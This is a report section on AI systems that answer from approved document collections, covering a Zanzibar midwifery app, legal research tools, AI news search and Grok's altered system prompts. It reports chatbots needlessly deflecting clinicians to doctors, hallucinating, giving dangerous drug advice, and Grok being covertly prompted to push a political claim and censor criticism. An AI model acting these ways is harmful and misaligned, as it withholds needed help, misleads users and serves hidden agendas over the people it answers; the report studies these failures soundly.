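In all these tests, the model either receives the right document or searches the whole web. A service that answers from an approved collection falls between these two cases. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) evaluates an unusually well-documented example, an offline Android app that answers clinical questions from nurses and midwives in Zanzibar.

The MAM-AI app answers questions from 87 documents, including guidelines from the World Health Organization and the UK's NICE, field manuals for clinics with few resources, and standards from Tanzania and Zanzibar. Software split them into 63,650 passages. For each question, the app finds the three best-matching passages and gives them to a small version of Google's Gemma 4, which writes an answer with citations. The app is still a prototype. A planned trial with nurse-midwives did not go ahead, and language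 models did all the scoring, so the evidence covers answers to test questions, not patient care.

With its original prompt, Gemma 4 often told the user to see a doctor, which is useless to a midwife who may be the only clinician present. Ren rewrote the prompt to tell the model that the user was a clinician, that it should give first-line treatment before suggesting a referral, and that it could name standard drugs and doses.

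To see how this affected faithfulness, Ren gave the model correct passages for 2,989 questions, which removed search errors from the test. One model flagged suspect answers, and GPT-5 then sorted the flagged answers by their main fault:

| Main fault | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 27 | 7 |
| Left something out | 63 | 26 |
| Added an unsupported claim | 28 | 55 |
| Contradicted the passages | 51 | 44 |

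Refusals and omissions fell by 57 in total, while unsupported claims and contradictions together rose by 20, from 2.6% of all answers to 3.3%. That looks like a good trade if the additions are mostly harmless. The judge compared each answer with only three passages, so a claim it marked as unsupported can still be true.

The true rates are probably higher, because the first model missed some faults. Ren had GPT-5 recheck 50 unflagged answers from each condition and extrapolated to rates of 19% and 23%, a change in the same direction as in the flagged rates. Ren rightly distrusts these estimates. The same method gave a rate of 96% for the condition with the fewest flagged faults, apparently because its answers were the longest.

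### Harmful answers and the choice of model

Ren then tested the whole system, with its real search step, on 312 clinical cases written by nurses in Kenya. A judge model counted how many key facts from a physician's list appeared in each answer and rated the harm the answer could do. A "dangerous" answer would harm the patient if followed, and a "potentially harmful" one poses a smaller risk that someone would often catch.

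| Model and prompt | Key facts given | Deflected | Potentially harmful | Dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, original | 13.9% | 32.7% | 12.8% | 0 |
| Gemma 4, new | 27.9% | 3.2% | 15.7% | 1 |
| Gemma 3n, original | 29.7% | 1.9% | 24.4% | 4 |
| Gemma 3n, new | 35.1% | 0.6% | 31.4% | 11 |

Gemma 3n, an alternative of the same size, was more helpful under both prompts, but some of its advice was alarming. For a jaundiced newborn with an infection, it recommended ceftriaxone, an antibiotic that can cause brain damage in such babies. It also recommended about a tenth of the correct penicillin dose for syphilis and advised bursting the blisters on a burn. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, reviewed the flagged answers and classified about ten of Gemma 3n's eleven under the new prompt as real and serious errors. It classified Gemma 4's single flagged answer as ordinary first aid for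 a choking child. Ren is not a clinician and notes that clinicians still have to review these verdicts.

Ren chose Gemma 4, and the faithfulness test supports that choice. Given the same correct passages, Gemma 3n contradicted or added to them about twice as often. The same new prompt led to additional dangerous answers from one model and almost none from the other. Even so, about one in six of the chosen system's answers was potentially harmful, a high rate for an app meant for understaffed wards.

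### When retrieval doesn't improve the answers

The approved documents did not raise the average score. With the new prompt, Gemma 4 gave 32.8% of the key facts without passages and 27.9% with them. A better search method raised the share of relevant passages on the Kenyan cases from 27% to 40%, but the share of key facts given under the original prompt stayed at about 12.5%. On a second medical test, retrieval lowered the scores of larger models more than those of small ones, presumably because the larger models already had more of the information in the passages.

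As in the Trust-Align tests, some of this loss may come from scoring that rewards facts recalled from memory, which penalizes a model for keeping to three short passages as its designers wanted. Ren keeps retrieval because it lets a midwife check the source and can supply local protocols that the model doesn't know. These are good reasons, but they concern checking and coverage, so a developer who expects approved documents to make answers more complete should run the same comparison first.

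The averages also hide large differences between individual questions. Ren described the same pregnant patient in two ways. When the question mentioned "severe nausea", the search found a section on treatment, and the answer included several drugs and a full set of tests. When the question used the medical term, "hyperemesis gravidarum", the search returned a definition from the same source, a general section with no drug names, and an exercise for students. The answer was then only that the patient would get "an antiemetic", even though the treatment section was still in the collection.

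It would be useful if the app could detect a bad set of passages and fall back on the model's memory or decline. Ren tried to do this with the similarity score the search already produces. At the strictest cut-off, the app would have kept only 24% of the passages that fully answered a question, and most of the passages it kept would not have fully answered one.

### Legal and government services

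In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested three paid legal research products on 202 questions and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law incorrectly or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. GPT-4, answering without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%.

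Tools with access to a professional database made fewer errors but still made many. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had about the same hallucination rate but differed in usefulness. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of them. Some questions contained false premises or other known traps, so a lawyer's ordinary queries might cause fewer errors. The vendors have also changed their products since the tests in 2024.

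Approving a document once isn't enough, as an error by Lexis+ AI shows. Asked about abortion restrictions, it applied the "undue burden" standard from a 1992 Supreme Court case that the court had overruled in 2022. The 1992 judgment is genuine, and a legal database has to keep it because lawyers need to read overruled cases. The model needed a reliable signal that the case was no longer good law, and it had to act on that signal.

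GOV.UK Chat answers questions using the British government's own website. In January 2024, the Government Digital Service reported that nearly 70% of users in an early pilot found the answers useful, but that accuracy fell short of what people expect from an official site. It also found a few hallucinations, mostly in response to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Users can judge well whether an answer is clear and relevant, but they are poor judges of whether it is true because they asked about something they didn't know. Satisfaction surveys therefore can't replace expert checks.

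### News and the open web

A system that searches the open web has much more material to draw on, most of it unapproved. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025), the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools on a basic task, finding the source of a text. Its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an extract from every article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. An ordinary Google search for each extract returned the original among the first three results.

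The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, 94%. Chatbots rarely declined to answer when they couldn't find the article, and the paid versions gave confident but wrong answers more often than the free ones. Some tools invented links, and some cited copies of an article on other sites. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee a correct citation.

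Identifying an extract is an odd task, and a tool that fails at it may still summarise the news correctly. Some of the publishers also blocked the tools' crawlers, so declining to answer may have been the right response for their articles. But a reader can't check an answer if its link doesn't work.

For the European Broadcasting Union and BBC study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. They rated about 3,000 responses for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion, and found a significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of responses, and 20% had major problems with accuracy, including outdated information. ChatGPT, for example, named Pope Francis as the current pope after his death.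 Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its responses, largely because of its sourcing.

The 45% figure for the open web is not comparable with the 17% to 33% for the legal databases, so the gap doesn't show that closed collections are safer. The journalists counted missing context and weak attribution, which the legal study did not, and the two studies used different questions, models and graders. A fair test would put the same questions to one model twice, once with the approved collection and once with the open web, but nobody seems to have published one.

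False claims in the news can spread for days before any reliable source has written about them, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with leaflets and statutes. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, before and after it published articles on them. Multiple models gave misinformation at both times. Before publication, a search may have found little except the false claim. Afterwards, the search may have missed the correction or ranked it below the original claim, or the model may have read both and relied on the wrong one. The result shows that publishing a correction is not enough to make chatbots use it, but it doesn't show how often chatbots are wrong about the news in general, because Full Fact chose claims that it already knew to be false or misleading.

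### Where the failures come from

Most of these failures fall into five types. In the table, "curation" means better selection and upkeep of the documents a system answers from, not of its training data.

| Failure | Example | Could better curation of the documents prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong passage retrieved | MAM-AI's search returned a definition and a student exercise in place of treatment advice | Partly |
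| Passage misread | Gemma 4 contradicted correct passages in 44 of 2,989 answers | Only where the documents conflict |
| Unsupported addition | Gemma 4 added claims in 55 of the same answers | Rarely |
| Wrong citation | Search tools invented links or cited copies of news articles | Copies yes, invented links no |
| Outdated source | Lexis+ AI applied an overruled legal standard | Yes, if someone removes or marks the old text |

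Outdated sources are the clearest reason to improve curation, which has to be continuous. A hospital, for example, could withdraw an old leaflet on the day the new one appears. A legal database needs to label outdated sources instead, but the prompt experiments give some reason to doubt that a model will take the labels into account.

Curation can also fix some retrieval errors. The student exercise, for example, should not have been in MAM-AI's collection. Filling gaps is also up to whoever maintains the documents, since no search method can find text that isn't there. When Ren pooled the results of seven search methods, 3.5% of the Kenyan questions had no relevant passage, and 10.6% had none that was complete and specific. But the nausea question failed even though the right section was in the collection. The remedy there is a search step that recognises both names for the condition.

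A model can misread good text or add claims the text doesn't support, and giving it more good text does little to prevent either error. Fine-tuning on source-supported answers is meant to reduce these errors, and it did so for ClimateGPT. Ren proposes training the small model similarly, on pairs of passages and faithful answers, but has not tried it. None of the tests of deployed systems compares versions of a model trained on differently filtered data, so they can't show which filter works better.

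Some apparent misreadings are disagreements between approved documents. Ren found 16 cases in which the model received two passages with conflicting advice and the judge faulted it for contradicting one of them. One World Health Organization document defines the active phase of labour as starting when the cervix has opened to 4 centimetres, and another uses 5 centimetres. A field manual recommends repeating emergency contraception if the patient vomits within three hours, while the World Health Organization's limit is two hours. Deleting one passage from each pair would remove the conflict, but only a clinician can decide which.

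## Cases where the approved text was wrong, altered or one-sided

The prompt experiments found that models often repeat false text, but they can't show how such text gets past an approval process. Documented cases can show this, but not how often it happens, because cases that nobody notices never get documented.

### An unauthorised change to Grok's prompt

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to users on the social network X. Like most chatbots, it has a system prompt, which is text the developer places before every conversation. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said someone made an unauthorised change to this prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

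Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence behind it, in reply to questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service's new name (Newsday, 2025). When Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show and asked, "is this true?", Grok called the genocide claim highly controversial and summarised the case for it.

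Users noticed almost immediately. Golbeck concluded that someone had inserted the response, because a chatbot's answers normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points. The replies had largely stopped by the next day, and xAI published its explanation that evening. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the replies 24 hours a day.

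xAI did not name the person responsible or disclose the inserted text. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*, reported that Grok had attributed its replies to instructions from the company. That account came before xAI's statement and partly agrees with it, but chatbots also make up explanations for their own behaviour, so it's weak evidence about who did what.

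xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one bypassed it. A similar change in February had instructed Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone.

People noticed the May change to Grok quickly because it was clumsy and affected answers to questions that weren't about South Africa. Golbeck thought its writer had meant the answer to appear much less often. If the change had affected only questions about South Africa, each reply would have looked like an ordinary, somewhat slanted answer. To find the cause, someone would probably have had to compare Grok's answers before and after the change.

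### What the published prompts left out

Grok failed again on July 8, 2025, two months after xAI promised to publish the chatbot's prompts. It posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed an update that had made Grok susceptible to X users' posts, including extremist ones.

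The independent AI researcher Simon Willison looked for the cause in the published prompts. His best guess was a pair of instructions, one of which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI blamed different lines in its analysis, including one telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison found that this line appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts, so outsiders had been checking a text that differed from the one in use.

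Later fixes did appear in the published prompts. The newly released Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme about MechaHitler, which in effect made the chatbot's earlier output one of its sources. xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity. It also instructed Grok not to base its opinions on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, because the model had been searching for those when users asked for its opinions.

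Willison suggested having software publish each new prompt automatically when xAI deploys it, since the manual process had failed. That would have closed the gap in July, though the public would still have to trust that the published text was the text in use. An outside auditor with access to the live system could check this. Even a complete prompt doesn't fully explain a model's behaviour. Willison quotes Ian Bicking's objection that such a prompt change would not push other companies' models into racism, so xAI's looser approach to safety presumably also played a part.

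### Ruwiki's edited copy of Wikipedia

Someone evaded the approval process in the Grok case, but at the Russian online encyclopedia Ruwiki, the approvers themselves altered the text as a matter of policy.

Two recent articles present Ruwiki as a model for trustworthy AI answers. IBTimes UK's *The Blue Footnote Illusion* (2026), which the site labels as contributor content, describes a closed system checked by editors. In *Who Gets Credit for the Knowledge in AI Responses*, Scott (2026) writes that Ruwiki's AI assistant relies entirely on verified encyclopedia articles, developed with academic institutions, libraries and archives. Scott's article reads like promotion. It gives no error rates and doesn't mention that Ruwiki edits its articles to comply with Russian law.

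*Russia invests in a homemade Wikipedia*, an independent account by The Bell, reported that Ruwiki began with copies of all 1.9 million Russian Wikipedia articles. Its leader, Vladimir Medeyko, used to direct Wikimedia RU, the Russian non-profit that supported Wikipedia. Two sources told The Bell that the state bank VTB was paying for the project, but Ruwiki said its investors had no links to the state.

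Unlike its funding, Ruwiki's editorial policy is not disputed. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024) reported that Ruwiki regularly removes criticism of the government, reports of torture in prisons, and references to people the state has labelled "foreign agents". Medeyko told the paper that Ruwiki is a Russian organisation and that Russia has its own laws.

Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, measured the changes. They matched about 1.9 million Ruwiki articles from May to September 2023 with the Wikipedia versions they came from:

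| Article in Ruwiki | Share of articles | Share of Russian Wikipedia's page views |
|---|---|---|
| Text changed | 0.96% | 9.6% |
| Only other elements changed, such as references or tags | 0.79% | 4.6% |
| Copied unchanged, or missing | 98.25% | 85.8% |

Ruwiki's editors had changed so few articles that an auditor checking the accuracy of 100 articles picked at random would have about a 38% chance of finding no altered text. The changed articles were much more popular than average, so an auditor who picked articles in proportion to their readership would almost certainly find some altered text.

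About 44% of the changes concerned occupied territory, sanctions or the wording used for the war in Ukraine. Some of the others were not distortions and only updated tags or added age labels. Ruwiki's editors replaced "Donetsk Oblast" with "Donetsk People's Republic", for example, and removed words such as "invasion". They had changed 77.5% of the articles linked to both Ukraine and Russia. They often added Russian government sources and deleted Ukrainian ones, so a reader who followed the references would also have found a different selection of evidence. The comparison left out articles that Ruwiki had written from scratch, and the editors have had three years to make further changes.

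Ruwiki's AI assistant launched in October 2024. According to Meduza's *A useless add-on* (2025), Yandex's language model YandexGPT writes the answers from Ruwiki's articles and links to the ones it used. One of those articles opens by calling the war in Ukraine "an indirect military confrontation between Russia and the U.S. and NATO". An answer that repeated this line and linked to the article would be faithful to its source.

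Meduza, an independent outlet that the Russian authorities have banned, found that Yandex's model now gave vague answers to questions it had refused a year earlier, such as what people might criticise Vladimir Putin for. Perhaps approved text made the developers more willing to let the model discuss such subjects, though Yandex may simply have changed the model in the meantime. Meduza did not test the model systematically, so its findings are weak evidence of how often the model misleads users.

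The assistant also recommended services for getting round Russia's website blocks, presumably because the editors hadn't got to the relevant articles. This is another reason to doubt the promotional claim. Ruwiki has about two million entries, most of them apparently copied from Wikipedia, and it is hard to believe that its editors have checked them all, even against their own rules.

Medeyko has also announced plans to use Ruwiki for training language models. If a developer filtered training data by source support and used Ruwiki as the source, the filter would keep the altered claims and delete accurate ones that contradict them. Filtering by model knowledge might work better, because a model pretrained on a wide range of text would probably have learned the original version. None of the training experiments tested whether it does, and any advantage would disappear if the pretraining text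 had the same slant.

### China's rules on training data

Ruwiki applies national law to one collection. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, regulate what developers may train on. They require providers to use training data from lawful sources and to take steps to make that data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. The services must also uphold "core socialist values".

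A national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets a procedure for this. Before collecting text from a source, a developer should check a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. That includes material that conflicts with those values, so a source could fail because of its politics even if everything in it was true.

Chatbots from Chinese companies often decline political questions about China or give the government's position. The standard's rules on sources may be one cause, but it also calls for keyword lists and for tests to check that the model refuses certain questions. Developers can produce the same behaviour through fine-tuning, a system prompt or a filter on the finished answer, so the answers alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

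There is better evidence that the choice of source can matter. Trokhymovych and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yang and Roberts, who compared language systems trained on Wikipedia with ones trained on an online encyclopedia subject to national regulation. The two groups linked political concepts with significantly different adjectives. Yang and Roberts studied numerical representations of words rather than chatbots, so we can't infer from their result how much of a modern Chinese model's behaviour comes from its sources. To find out, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models on differently vetted text and ask both the same political questions.

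### The argument about capture

Concern about cases like these predates today's chatbots. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed that society hold AI systems to a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Certification bodies would assess whole systems, and adjudication bodies would rule on disputed statements.

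Any body that rules on what is true would make mistakes, because nobody knows everything that is true. Evans and colleagues worry more that political interests could capture such a body. In a politicised field, someone could appoint sympathetic judges, human or AI, who issue slanted rulings. Later rulings could then cite these as precedent, or rely on AI systems that the same body has already certified as truthful, so the slant could persist long after the people who introduced it have gone.

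The danger is arguably greater with bodies that approve sources than with the adjudicators Evans and colleagues had in mind. Adjudicators rule on statements that somebody has already seen and challenged, but bodies that approve sources act before the model writes anything, so users never see the excluded text and have nothing to challenge.

Evans and colleagues reply that some norms or laws for AI truthfulness will probably develop whether or not anyone plans them, so the risk of bad standards is a reason to think about good ones early. They also doubt that the market alone would make AI systems truthful, because customers can't detect every falsehood and much of the benefit of truthful systems goes to people other than the buyer.

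If a developer approves no sources, a search engine's ranking still determines what the model sees. When Grok 4 looked up its own surname, nobody had vetted the results, and it repeated the most viral text. Outsiders can also plant false or hostile text in the collections and web pages that such systems search.

This shows that leaving sources unvetted has its own risks, but not that vetting is always better. The open web contains more errors than a good collection, but those errors tend to conflict, so a reader has some chance of noticing that the sources disagree. If one group gains control of a vetted collection, it can give everyone the same wrong answer. The case for vetting is therefore strongest for subjects like medicine doses, where people broadly agree on how to settle a dispute, and weakest for contested political questions. Evans and colleagues take a similar view, proposing rules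 that catch egregious untruths but still let an AI system express almost any opinion with suitable caveats.

### How well the safeguards hold up

Publishing the list of sources has limited value. Ruwiki's assistant already links to the articles it uses, so readers can trace a claim, but the links don't show what the editors removed. Publication works better when outsiders can also see how the text has changed.

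Trokhymovych and colleagues used dated revision histories to expose Ruwiki's edits. They found the last version of each article that Wikipedia and Ruwiki shared, then compared it with Ruwiki's latest. Without those histories, it would have been much harder to tell Ruwiki's edits from changes that Wikipedia's volunteers had made. A hospital could similarly record which version of a leaflet its chatbot used for each answer. If someone later found a misprinted dose, staff could identify the patients who might have received it. A version history shows that a text changed, but it doesn't show which version is right.

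Checking a claim against several sources can help catch errors if the sources are independent. If three sources are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority of them will be wrong about 2.8% of the time. If two of them copied the third, the figure stays at 10%. Ruwiki and Russian Wikipedia are not independent, because most of their articles began as the same text. Their agreement is almost no evidence that a claim is true, though a disagreement between them is a useful warning.

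Evans and colleagues suggest having several bodies evaluate truthfulness, but warn that more bodies also mean more chances for someone to capture at least one. Suppose there are five, each with an independent 10% chance of capture. The chance that at least one is captured is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, while the chance that a majority are is only about 0.9%. Requiring a majority to agree therefore protects much better against capture than letting a developer pick whichever body is most convenient. The calculation fails if one government can pressure all five, because the risks are then no longer independent.

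Their other suggestion is a decentralised body modelled on something like Wikipedia, whose many scattered and often anonymous contributors are hard to control. Russia has tested this idea. Kolomychenko (2026), in *What Will Happen if Russia Designates Wikipedia as "Undesirable"?*, reports that Wikipedia's owner, the Wikimedia Foundation, appears to have ignored every Russian demand to remove articles about the war. But in November 2026 prosecutors warned that they might label the foundation "undesirable". Wikipedia's editors in Russia, and anyone there who shared a link to it, could then face criminal charges. So although a state may not be able to control the encyclopedia, it can make writing for it or citing it as a second source dangerous.

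A way to request corrections matters most when the people who approve the text have a reason to resist them. Belsat (2024) reported that Ruwiki lets users edit articles on non-political topics, which excludes most of the changes that worry its critics. Grok's users complained publicly and xAI responded within two days, though xAI also considered the problem an error. For an approved collection, it would make sense to send complaints to someone other than the person who approved the text. Evans and colleagues add that an adjudicating body should base its rulings on outside evidence rather than its own precedents, so that new evidence can overturn them.

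The last safeguard is to show users when sources disagree. Evans and colleagues would allow an AI system to state that the official adjudicator would probably consider a claim false, and then make the claim anyway so that people can reassess it. A chatbot could likewise disclose that a claim contradicts an approved document and still make it, though retrieving a conflicting source would be safer than relying on the model alone to identify errors in the document.

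Presenting a claim as disputed can also mislead readers. Grok's reply about the dog show presented the genocide claim as a controversy with two sides, which made a poorly supported claim seem more credible than it was. A useful answer would include the evidence for each side.
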